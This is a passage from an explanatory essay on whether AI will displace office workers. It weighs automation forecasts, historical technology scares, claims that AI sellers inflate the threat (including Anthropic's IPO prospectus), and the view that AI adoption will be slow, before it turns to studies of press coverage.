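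ITIF then compared the scores with actual job growth. The American economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, had grown by 16.4 per cent, while recreational therapists, ranked safest, had shrunk by 8.9 per cent. Occupations with higher scores did slightly worse overall, but the correlation was only 0.26, which means the scores accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the differences in job growth between occupations.

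Coelli and Borland found that the scores did not improve forecasts of employment from 2013 to 2018 once they allowed for whether each job was routine, a distinction economists already used. Orben describes a similar reinvention of the wheel in psychology. Coelli and Borland also questioned the judgement of the workshop's experts, who had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable even though these jobs include interviewing staff and giving advice.

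A newer comparison is more favourable to Frey and Osborne. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, using the 2013 scores. The last two columns of this table come from counting the results they list for each occupation.

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment | Lost any jobs | Lost a quarter or more |
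| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | 7 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 | 4 |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 | 0 |

The averages give every occupation equal weight, so small ones can distort them. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 per cent, and without them employment in the high-risk occupations would have fallen by about 6 per cent on average. Employment of telemarketers, also at high risk, fell by 51 per cent. The pandemic affected all these figures, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the losses. They also drew the 70 occupations from lists of jobs where AI is most and least useful, so the sample isn't typical.

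Even so, the table seems to conflict with Thierer's R Street Institute article, which says that most of the occupations Frey and Osborne considered most endangered gained jobs. In this sample, most of the high-risk occupations lost jobs. The scores were useless for forecasting total employment but somewhat useful for identifying which occupations would do badly.

### Alarms about products

Established companies have also misjudged new products. In the early 1930s American newspaper publishers feared that radio would take their readers and advertisers, so they pressed news agencies to stop supplying broadcasters. An agreement in December 1933 limited the networks to two five-minute news bulletins a day, but it soon collapsed. American daily papers sold about 40 million copies a day in both 1930 and 1940, and more than 60 million by the 1980s.

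Film studios had similar fears about the video recorder. Jack Valenti, head of their trade association, told Congress in 1982 that the machine was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. Universal and Disney had already sued Sony, which made the recorders, and the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984. By the late 1980s the studios were earning more from home video than from American cinemas.

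Valenti was right that the VCR would let people watch films at home and that they would switch to it, but he failed to see that they would pay for those films. The studios depended less on cinema tickets than he thought, because they could sell the same films again on video.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The cash machine is probably the favourite example of people who hold this view. Debunking Degrowth's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* groups it with tractors and spreadsheets as inventions that were expected to cause lasting unemployment but didn't. Cash machines do the task bank tellers were best known for, yet the number of tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, when the country had about 400,000 machines.

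The economist James Bessen explained why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. The machines made a branch cheaper to run, and the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches, 43 per cent more in urban areas, helped by looser rules on where they could open them. Every 100 urban branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other services.

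Many accounts stop in about 2010. Since then, customers have moved to banking by phone and computer, banks have closed branches, and the number of tellers has fallen to roughly 350,000. Cash machines had made branches more attractive to open by reducing the labour each one needed, but phone banking removed much of the need for branches, and therefore for tellers.

The example therefore supports two different forecasts for AI. If AI makes lawyers cheaper, people may buy more legal advice and law firms may keep hiring. But if people stop going to law firms altogether, cheaper lawyers will not keep those firms in business. Whether a prediction looks right also depends on when someone checks it. In 2010 a writer could call the fear for tellers a false alarm, but that was no longer possible by 2026, even though the people who first raised the alarm blamed the wrong machine. Newspapers likewise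 survived radio but then lost most of their print readers and much of their advertising to the internet.

### The trouble with lists of failed predictions

New technology did quickly displace some workers and products. Factories replaced most handloom weavers after 1815. The British cotton industry had around 240,000 of them in 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Mokyr and colleagues report that the incomes of such home workers fell even as factory wages rose. Typesetters, who arranged metal type for printing, had a strong union and high pay until computers took over the work. The New York Times printed its last edition from hot metal type in 1978. Digital cameras destroyed most of the market for photographic film, and Kodak, which had dominated it, filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

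These losses are compatible with the record on total employment. A weaver's job can disappear while the country gains two jobs elsewhere, and the weaver may get neither. Mokyr and his colleagues point out that it was often the weavers' children who became engineers and telegraph operators. The prediction that there will be plenty of jobs therefore doesn't rebut a claim that AI threatens a particular job, and it is even less relevant to a claim that AI threatens a product.

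Lists of failed alarms also mislead because they leave out the alarms that came true, which people stop calling panics. Suppose forecasters say 100 occupations will disappear, and 30 do. Someone who collects amusing mistakes picks 20 of the other 70. Every forecast on that list is wrong, although the forecasters were right 30 per cent of the time.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, which is about fears for human survival, places AI at the end of a series of earlier panics, all of which it calls mistaken. A list made up only of panics would almost always give that impression, because it leaves out alarms that proved correct. Even the Pessimists Archive mentions that recorded sound visibly hurt musicians, so that alarm was at least partly correct.

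To avoid choosing cases in hindsight, researchers can set the list of predictions before anyone knows the results. Frey and Osborne did this in 2013 when they scored 702 occupations for their risk of automation, so their often-mocked study is more useful than a collection of headlines.

### What base rate the record supports

Permanent mass unemployment did not follow the alarms of the Luddites, the 1930s, the early 1960s, about 1980 or Rifkin in 1995. Its base rate, or how often it has happened in similar cases, is therefore zero out of five, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n cases without the event. With five alarms, that is one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

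The figure is rough, because the rule assumes that the alarms are independent and that AI is the same kind of case. But five cases support it better than they support "this never happens". It would also justify some preparation under the reasoning that Amodei's supporters apply to unlikely harms.

For a single occupation, the risk looks higher. In the Broady table, 11 of the 54 occupations with high or moderate risk scores, or about one in five, lost at least a quarter of their jobs in five years. None of the 16 low-risk occupations did. The sample is small and unusual, so one in five is a starting point that people in exposed occupations can adjust using what they know about their own work. Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list for products.

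### Whether AI differs in kind

Base rates from past technologies are useful only if AI resembles those technologies. Those who think it doesn't say that earlier machines replaced muscle and dexterity, and people moved into work that required thought. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and his colleagues, argues that machines now substitute for human brains, which leaves people only their smiles and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do. It asks whether "peak horse" could have a human equivalent. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because engines created no new work for them.

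Frey and Osborne's study gives this argument some support. They thought creative and social skills would protect many jobs from computers. Broady and colleagues find that AI has since weakened both protections, citing a study in which AI models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56 per cent, though such scores don't show that AI can do jobs that need these skills.

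The counterargument is that people have said this before. In the 1950s the International Labour Organization was already discussing factories run by "electronic brains", according to the Pessimists Archive. Unlike horses, people can also retrain, start businesses and spend their wages on one another's services. Mokyr and his colleagues called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, but still judged lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, so Amodei's objection about low pay applies to it too.

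The argument that AI differs from earlier technologies is stronger than its critics admit. The electronic brains of the 1950s could not write a letter, so the fact that alarm about them proved wrong is weak evidence about machines that can. In the past, new jobs went to people because machines could not do them. If AI can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, inventing more tasks will not help, and past recoveries will be a poor guide. The old pattern can continue if people keep an advantage in enough kinds of work, including physical work and work where customers want a human being. In *King Ludd is Still Dead*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Kenneth Rogoff grants that the optimists have been right by and large and then asks "but for how much longer?"

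The Economist thinks AI-driven mass unemployment would be unprecedented but not impossible, and suggests signs to watch for. American output per person would grow by more than 2.5 per cent a year, a pace that no leading economy has exceeded for long since 1300. Profits would jump while real wages stayed weak. Many industries would shed jobs at once, most likely during a recession, when firms have to cut costs to survive.

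## The case that the threat is exaggerated by those who gain from it

Most people cannot test for themselves whether AI is about to outdo office workers, so they rely on people who know the technology, many of whom sell it. Critics of the industry argue that the sellers exaggerate the threat because alarm works as advertising. When Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs, employers also heard that it could do much of the work they pay junior staff for.

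### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) to describe criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode featuring Vinsel, applied the idea to fears about human survival, but it fits fears about jobs at least as well.

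In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term "criti-hype" with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Doctorow thinks Meta impresses investors by overstating how well its technology makes people buy things, and he calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds repeats Meta's claim and disagrees only about whether that power is good.

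Similarly, when a company announces that its AI does a lawyer's work, a critic may reply that lawyers will be ruined, though neither has checked whether the AI can do the work. The critic accepts that the AI is capable, and often that clients will switch to it, and argues only about the consequences.

Vinsel also thinks criti-hype wastes attention. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that researchers who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and neglect what hurts people now.

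Anthropic's list of dangers allows a rough check on whether sellers encourage this. In October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) compared it with a catalogue of AI harms he had compiled at Tufts University. The prospectus covers job displacement and rogue AI agents. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, in which workers lose abilities they no longer practise. Anthropic included dangers that imply a powerful product and left out one that might put buyers off. Vinsel's idea predicts this pattern, though Chakravorti was also promoting his own catalogue and chose which omissions to highlight.

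### *The AI Con*

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term that makes a mixed set of programs sound like one thinking machine. In their view, people who promise that AI will bring paradise and those who warn of ruin both credit it with powers it lacks, and so help to sell it.

Bender and Hanna think AI is more likely to make jobs worse than to eliminate them. An employer can use the threat of replacement to hold down pay, or can dismiss staff and hire cheaper contractors to correct the software's output. In a 2023 case that fits this account, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline soon after the helpline's staff formed a union, and planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa. The charity denied that Tessa was replacing the staff. It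 took the chatbot offline within weeks, after users reported that it was giving them dieting advice.

Bender and Hanna underestimated what AI can do. They describe language models as machines that string together likely words without understanding them. Todd's comparison of forecasts with results shows that anyone who concluded such models would remain weak was wrong. Their point about bargaining is still valid, because a threat to replace workers can hold down pay whether or not the software could do the job, and the threat may work even better if the software is good.

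### A market made of wages

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" was more than $30 trillion. The term means the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, whereas software companies usually count what customers spend on software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

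The $30 trillion figure comes from press reports of a planned pitch, not from the prospectus that Anthropic published two months later. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. In 2024 the biotechnology company Zymergen agreed to pay $30 million to settle an American regulator's charges that it had misled investors about its market before selling shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* therefore treated the figure's presence or absence in the prospectus as a test.

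If the reports are right, the pitch to investors and the warning to workers describe the same event. Employers could then pay Anthropic the money they now pay lawyers, accountants and engineers.

Fred Hickey, editor of the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, is one of the harshest critics of this pitch. He pointed out that the American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year, and called the claim "nonsense" that allows Wall Street and Silicon Valley to "extract as much money from unwitting 'investors' as possible" before the bubble bursts.

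Hickey compares a worldwide market with a single country, which makes the $30 trillion figure look more absurd than it is. World output is about $120 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of that, so $30 trillion would be about half of what the world's workers earn. The bigger problem is that employers would replace people with AI mainly because it was cheaper, so the market would be smaller than the wages it replaced. If AI cost a tenth as much as the people it replaced, $30 trillion of wages would become a $3 trillion market.

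Anthropic needs far less than the full amount. Its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in July, or 0.2 per cent of the claimed market, and it reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, or 0.7 per cent. Brunicki expects professional investors to ignore the headline number and forecast revenue themselves, but thinks small investors are more likely to take the number literally.

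AI companies do have a reason to look beyond software budgets. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that the industry needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing. An analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. Even if AI companies captured all of that, they would need another half a trillion dollars a year from consumers, advertisers or employers' wage budgets.

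### Who else gains

AI companies are not alone in having an interest in what people believe about AI and work.

| Who | Story that suits them | How they can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | AI can do whole jobs | Employers buy it, and investors pay more for shares |
| Employers | AI could replace you | Staff ask for less, and AI washing gives layoffs a respectable reason |
| Consultants | Your firm must change now | Worried clients pay for advice |
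| Short sellers | AI will ruin this company | They profit when its shares fall |
| Publishers and newsletter writers | Anything dramatic, in either direction | Readers, subscriptions and advertising |
| Governments | AI is causing the job losses | Voters blame AI instead of government policy |
| Incumbents and their shareholders | The threat is overblown | Customers renew, and shares recover |
| AI investors who fear regulation | AI creates jobs | Lighter rules and a friendlier public |

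A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Someone who shorted £100 of Thomson Reuters shares before their 17 per cent fall would have made about £17, minus fees. Short sellers can make this profit even if investors later decide that the alarm was false. But this motive does not show that any of them spread the story.

Publishers can always find a laid-off worker for a story about job losses. Between 1.5 and 2 million Americans are laid off or fired in a typical month, according to Truthdig's *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’*, so a company that cuts 5,000 jobs adds about 0.3 per cent to the usual total. Truthdig argues that news outlets in 2025 blamed AI for graduate unemployment on scant evidence and played down tariffs and federal job cuts. It says this could give the Trump administration an excuse for a recession. The essayist Freddie deBoer complains in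 *The Rage of the AI Guy* that the "stodgiest publications" push the most overheated claims. Truthdig and deBoer both choose examples that suit their case, and only a systematic count of stories could show how typical those examples are.

### Whether alarm is good for sales

The economics writer Noah Smith has the best-known reply to the idea that AI companies spread alarm to advertise their products. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) describes a door-to-door salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but leaves the whole family unable to work ever again, though he adds that they can probably go on welfare. Smith would show him out and call the FBI. He considers it a "huge own goal" for AI companies to say that they will make people economically obsolete. A frightened public is more likely to vote for restrictions, and a company that only wanted customers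 could promise to make their work easier.

Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, calls the companies' talk of job losses an odd marketing pitch that "seemed to reflect their honest expectations". He argues that those expectations have so far been wrong. He adds that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's technology circles, including people outside the AI industry, believes AI mainly displaces workers. People outside the industry have less to gain from saying so, which makes deliberate promotion a poor explanation for the belief as a whole.

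But the family in Smith's story both buys the microwave and is harmed by it. With AI, an employer buys the product and a worker may lose the job, so the same statement can attract the employer and repel the worker. Employers are very important to Anthropic. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million a year and that half of the Fortune 500 pay it $100,000.

Those large companies do not yet spend as if they were replacing their staff. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on Anthropic. Even if each of those dollars had replaced ten dollars of wages, they would have saved less than 1 per cent of their expenses.

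A company has every reason to make its best pitch to investors in its prospectus. Anthropic's devoted 69,800 words to risks, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The length proves little, however, because lawyers list dangers partly to make it harder for shareholders to sue over them later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly and played it down, trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

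Investors would lose everything in a catastrophe, which counts against the theory that talk of human extinction attracts them. This objection is much weaker for talk of job losses, because investors could profit handsomely from software that replaced paid staff.

Warnings can also hurt a company in court. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation".

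### Applying the same test to the sceptics

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence, because they might have made it anyway, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks a displacement claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true. If a disinterested expert would give the warning 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to about 63 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.38). If a salesman would give the warning 90 per cent of the time in either case, hearing it should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. People who reject the claim because a salesman made it are mistakenly lowering their estimate below 30 per cent.

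Those who call the threat overblown have interests too. Thomson Reuters and RELX need customers and shareholders to believe that legal databases have a future. ITIF, the think tank that mocked Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate, lists large technology companies among its supporters. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and Hickey has a newsletter. Sceptical statistics can also serve as publicity. *How to Argue With an AI Booster*, on Where's Your Ed At, approvingly quotes a report that 95 per cent of organisations got no return from generative AI, but adds that the way it was released looked like a PR firm angling for interviews.

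The same financial interest can also lead to opposite claims. Andreessen Horowitz, like Anthropic, profits when AI companies do well, yet it calls the job apocalypse a complete fantasy. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has publicly rejected Amodei's forecast. If a financial stake in AI can explain both the warning and the denial, readers can't use it to decide which to believe.

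Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, though that figure measures exposure, not job losses. Others were willing to lose money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let people in his position keep their shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that his forecasts were accurate.

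### Telling an honest mistake from a sales pitch

A company's private forecasts would be the best evidence of deliberate exaggeration. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the oil company ExxonMobil's internal climate projections with its public statements, and found that its scientists had accurately predicted warming that the company publicly cast doubt on. The equivalent for AI would be an internal budget that assumed customers would keep their staff, written while the chief executive was publicly predicting mass job losses. If the private forecasts matched the public ones and both proved wrong, the company would have made an honest mistake.

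Hiring plans could show whether AI companies act on their own predictions about jobs. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), but the company is growing fast and may hire more people of every kind, so the total is weak evidence. The share of new recruits who come straight from university would be more useful, as would the same figure for consultancies that tell clients they need fewer juniors.

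Spending is easier to observe than private belief. Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of computing, by Fried's account, though its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $16.3 billion. Its contracts include minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, although either side can cancel the large SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. Executives who privately thought AI was weak would be reckless to sign such contracts. But the spending suggests only that they expect customers to buy enormous amounts of AI. It doesn't show whether they expect that AI to replace employees or help them, since both uses require computing.

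Amodei has called for AI companies to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making clear that the company will not do most of this alone. That refusal is hard to interpret, because a sincere company might fear that rivals would overtake it, while an insincere one could call for a slowdown without giving anything up as long as nobody else agreed.

Top executives of listed American companies must report when they sell their company's shares. Some selling is normal for people whose wealth is tied up in one company. But if they sold heavily soon after telling the public that AI would take over much of the world's paid work, that would suggest they doubted the claim, or at least doubted that their own company would profit.

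## The case that the change is real but slow

Some people expect AI to transform most office work, but over several decades. In their view, a warning that the whole change will come within a few years can be sincere, and right about what AI can do, but wrong about the timing. They think people who dismiss AI also misjudge the speed when they decide, after a few quiet years, that the change isn't coming.

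The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but "on the timescale of decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI to stop improving, and they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI's progress is therefore not evidence against their argument.

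### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, for a 2025 World Bank conference, list these limits. Legal contract review illustrates how they work.

**Invention** is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind Claude. Herding limits it because when researchers crowd around one promising idea, fewer of them look for the next.

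**Innovation** means turning a method into a product, such as Anthropic's legal plugin. Products need to be reliable, and even a very capable model can be unreliable. If a model reviews 95 out of 100 contracts correctly, the demonstration is impressive, but the law firm doesn't know which five reviews are wrong, so a lawyer may still have to read all 100 contracts.

**Adoption** happens when people start using the product. They have to learn which tasks they can safely give it, and a better model doesn't make them learn much faster. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day.

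**Reorganisation**, which Narayanan calls adaptation, is usually the slowest stage because many people have to agree to the changes. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income if AI halves the hours, so it has to change how it charges. It also has to find another way to train junior lawyers who used to learn by reviewing contracts. Insurers and regulators have to decide who is liable for the software's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as a warning, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

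Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades.

Faster progress in the laboratory might make little difference if the last stages of change, adoption and reorganisation, take the longest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that invention takes one year, innovation two, adoption five and reorganisation twelve, or 20 years in all. Even if AI companies cut the first two stages to nothing, the change would still take 17 years.

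### How American factories took forty years to electrify

"The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, provides the best-known historical evidence for slow change. A dynamo is an electricity generator. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, in New York and London, in about 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors provided less than 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Their share was roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929.

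In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories.

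Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's two reasons for the delay. The old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design new ones and work out the details separately for many industries and places.

The first reason applies much less to AI, because a law firm can use a chatbot on the computers it already owns, without waiting for a building to wear out. The second reason applies fully, because people still have to work out how to organise a law firm or hospital around AI. Forty years is therefore a poor estimate for AI, and David warned against using the history of one technology to predict the timing of another. But electrification does show that a technology can spread quickly for decades before it has much effect on productivity.

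### Solow's remark about computers

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In *We'd better watch out* (New York Times Book Review, July 1987), the economist Robert Solow wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle the productivity paradox.

Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. By David's figures, it grew by about 1.4 per cent a year in the United States from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989, while businesses were buying computers.

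Economists offered three main explanations. The statistics might be missing the gains, computers might be oversold, or the gains might arrive only after firms had reorganised. David preferred the last but thought all three were partly right. Official figures missed some improvements in service, such as airline reservation desks that answered the telephone all night. Computers were also less widespread than they seemed, supplying under 5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and about 14 per cent in 1990. By that measure, computerisation in the late 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had in 1900, some twenty years before the productivity surge that came with electrification.

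American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which Pethokoukis thinks made David look prescient. The surge from computers was brief, though, and growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

David also explained why people err in both directions. Enthusiasts have what he called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. They see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When the change doesn't arrive on their schedule, other people dismiss the technology as a delusion. For example, a prediction in 1900 that electricity would transform factories within five years would have failed, but it would have been a mistake to conclude in 1905 that it never would.

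### More than a billion users

The main objection is that AI is spreading much faster than electricity or computers did. More than a billion people use it four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the internet took until about 2005 to reach a billion. A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a product can be made available to everyone quickly, but people take much longer to change how they work. They also consider the chart unfair because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They add that growth in the first two months mostly reflected curiosity, since ChatGPT apparently needed another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. This last argument is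 now less convincing, because curiosity alone can't account for more than a billion users.

Their better point is that the number of users, the hours of use and the amount of reorganised work are separate measures. Narayanan reports in his slides that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive in the hours when they used AI. These figures are old, but Todd's later figure of 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025 is also far below the share of people who use AI.

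Adoption figures can also combine different kinds of use. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using software to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

Reorganised work is the hardest of the three to measure. Surveys can count users and hours, but Narayanan would look for reorganisation in economic indicators, which take years to change. The figure of a billion users shows that adoption has begun very quickly, but it is weak evidence of how many firms have changed what they charge or whom they hire.

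Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the feeling that AI is moving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but later decided that it had a real cause. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a computer and a connection. A new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide against it. They accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

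### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI may be able to help redesign firms. It can write the code that connects it to old software, teach employees how to use it and draft new procedures. In the invented example above, halving the time for adoption and reorganisation as well would cut the remaining 17 years to eight and a half. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, as Amodei expects.

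AI might also improve itself by doing the research that produces better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this in 2025. They thought the field was nowhere close to it, and argued that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them. For example, a more capable model does not change the law on who may give legal advice. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

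By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). STABL's first listed question is how to measure progress towards AI self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, so this result may not last.

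The 2026 article also puts more weight on reform than the 2025 essay did. The essay argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, while the article says that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". It criticises people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed, as well as those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. If AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how to speed them up. They still believe that human and organisational change sets the pace, but if institutions can be reformed, the pace is partly a matter of choice. A government that speeds up drug trials or relaxes the rules on legal advice would therefore make the forecast of "decades" less accurate.

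*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. That criticism is fair, since Amodei's supporters also expect a slow start. The objection that AI can help with its own adoption is strongest where one person can decide to change, as in a small software company, and weaker in hospitals, courts and banks, where AI can draft a new procedure in minutes but many people have to approve it.

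### What slow change predicts for 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices could still lead to very different futures. Asked in 2025 what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025", which is too vague to test.

Narayanan is more specific about occupations, though he gives no dates. He expects most knowledge work to involve generative AI, as it now involves the internet. Over a few decades, the internet ruined some professions and helped people in most others. He also expects people to spend more time telling AI what to do and checking the results.

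The technology writer John Battelle (2026) makes a similar case for incumbents in *AI Is Just (Currently Bad) Software*. He argues that AI is a capability companies must build into their work, so software firms that help them do it will prosper and those that merely defend a shrinking customer base will fail. He points to IBM's move from office equipment to mainframe computers and to the recovery of some software shares in August 2026.

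These forecasts need dates and thresholds before anyone can check them. June 2030 is a useful date because Amodei's original five years will have just ended. The thresholds in this table are a rough translation of "decades", and neither Narayanan nor Battelle proposed them.

| Measure | What slow change predicts by June 2030 | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American unemployment | Below 10%, unless a recession with another cause raises it | 10% or more, with the losses concentrated in work that AI can do |
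| Occupations highly exposed to AI | About one in five has lost a quarter of its jobs since 2025, as in Broady's 2019–2024 sample | More than half have lost a quarter of their jobs |
| Large software and data companies | Most still earn most of their revenue from products they sold in 2025, now with AI built in | Most have lost half the revenue from those products |
| Work hours that involve AI | Well above 3.5%, but under half | More than half, with firms already reorganised around AI |

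The view could also prove wrong because AI changes too little. If AI still plays only a small part in office work in 2045, and productivity has grown no faster than before ChatGPT, the people who dismissed AI will have been closer to the truth than Narayanan and Kapoor.

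## Does the press exaggerate the threat? What studies of news coverage found

The news is where most people hear claims that AI will replace workers, and several writers on AI and work accuse the press of exaggerating them. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford University economic policy institute SIEPR, describes a "steady drumbeat of media articles" forecasting a grim future for white-collar work. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative industries, criticises headlines for consistently predicting the ruin of copywriters, illustrators and junior developers. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss*, Conor Smyth, writing for the media watchdog FAIR, named six outlets that he thinks exaggerated AI's effect on new graduates, including The New York Times, CBS and Axios.

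Content analyses provide counts instead of chosen examples, but most count how many articles make AI look good or bad. That doesn't show whether the articles exaggerate, because an accurate report of a real danger also makes AI look bad.

Positive coverage of AI can even imply a greater threat to jobs than negative coverage. A negative article about an AI system that keeps misreading contracts suggests that lawyers' jobs are safe, while a positive article about one that reviews a contract perfectly for £5 gives them strong reason to worry.

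### Before ChatGPT, the main complaint was that AI didn't work

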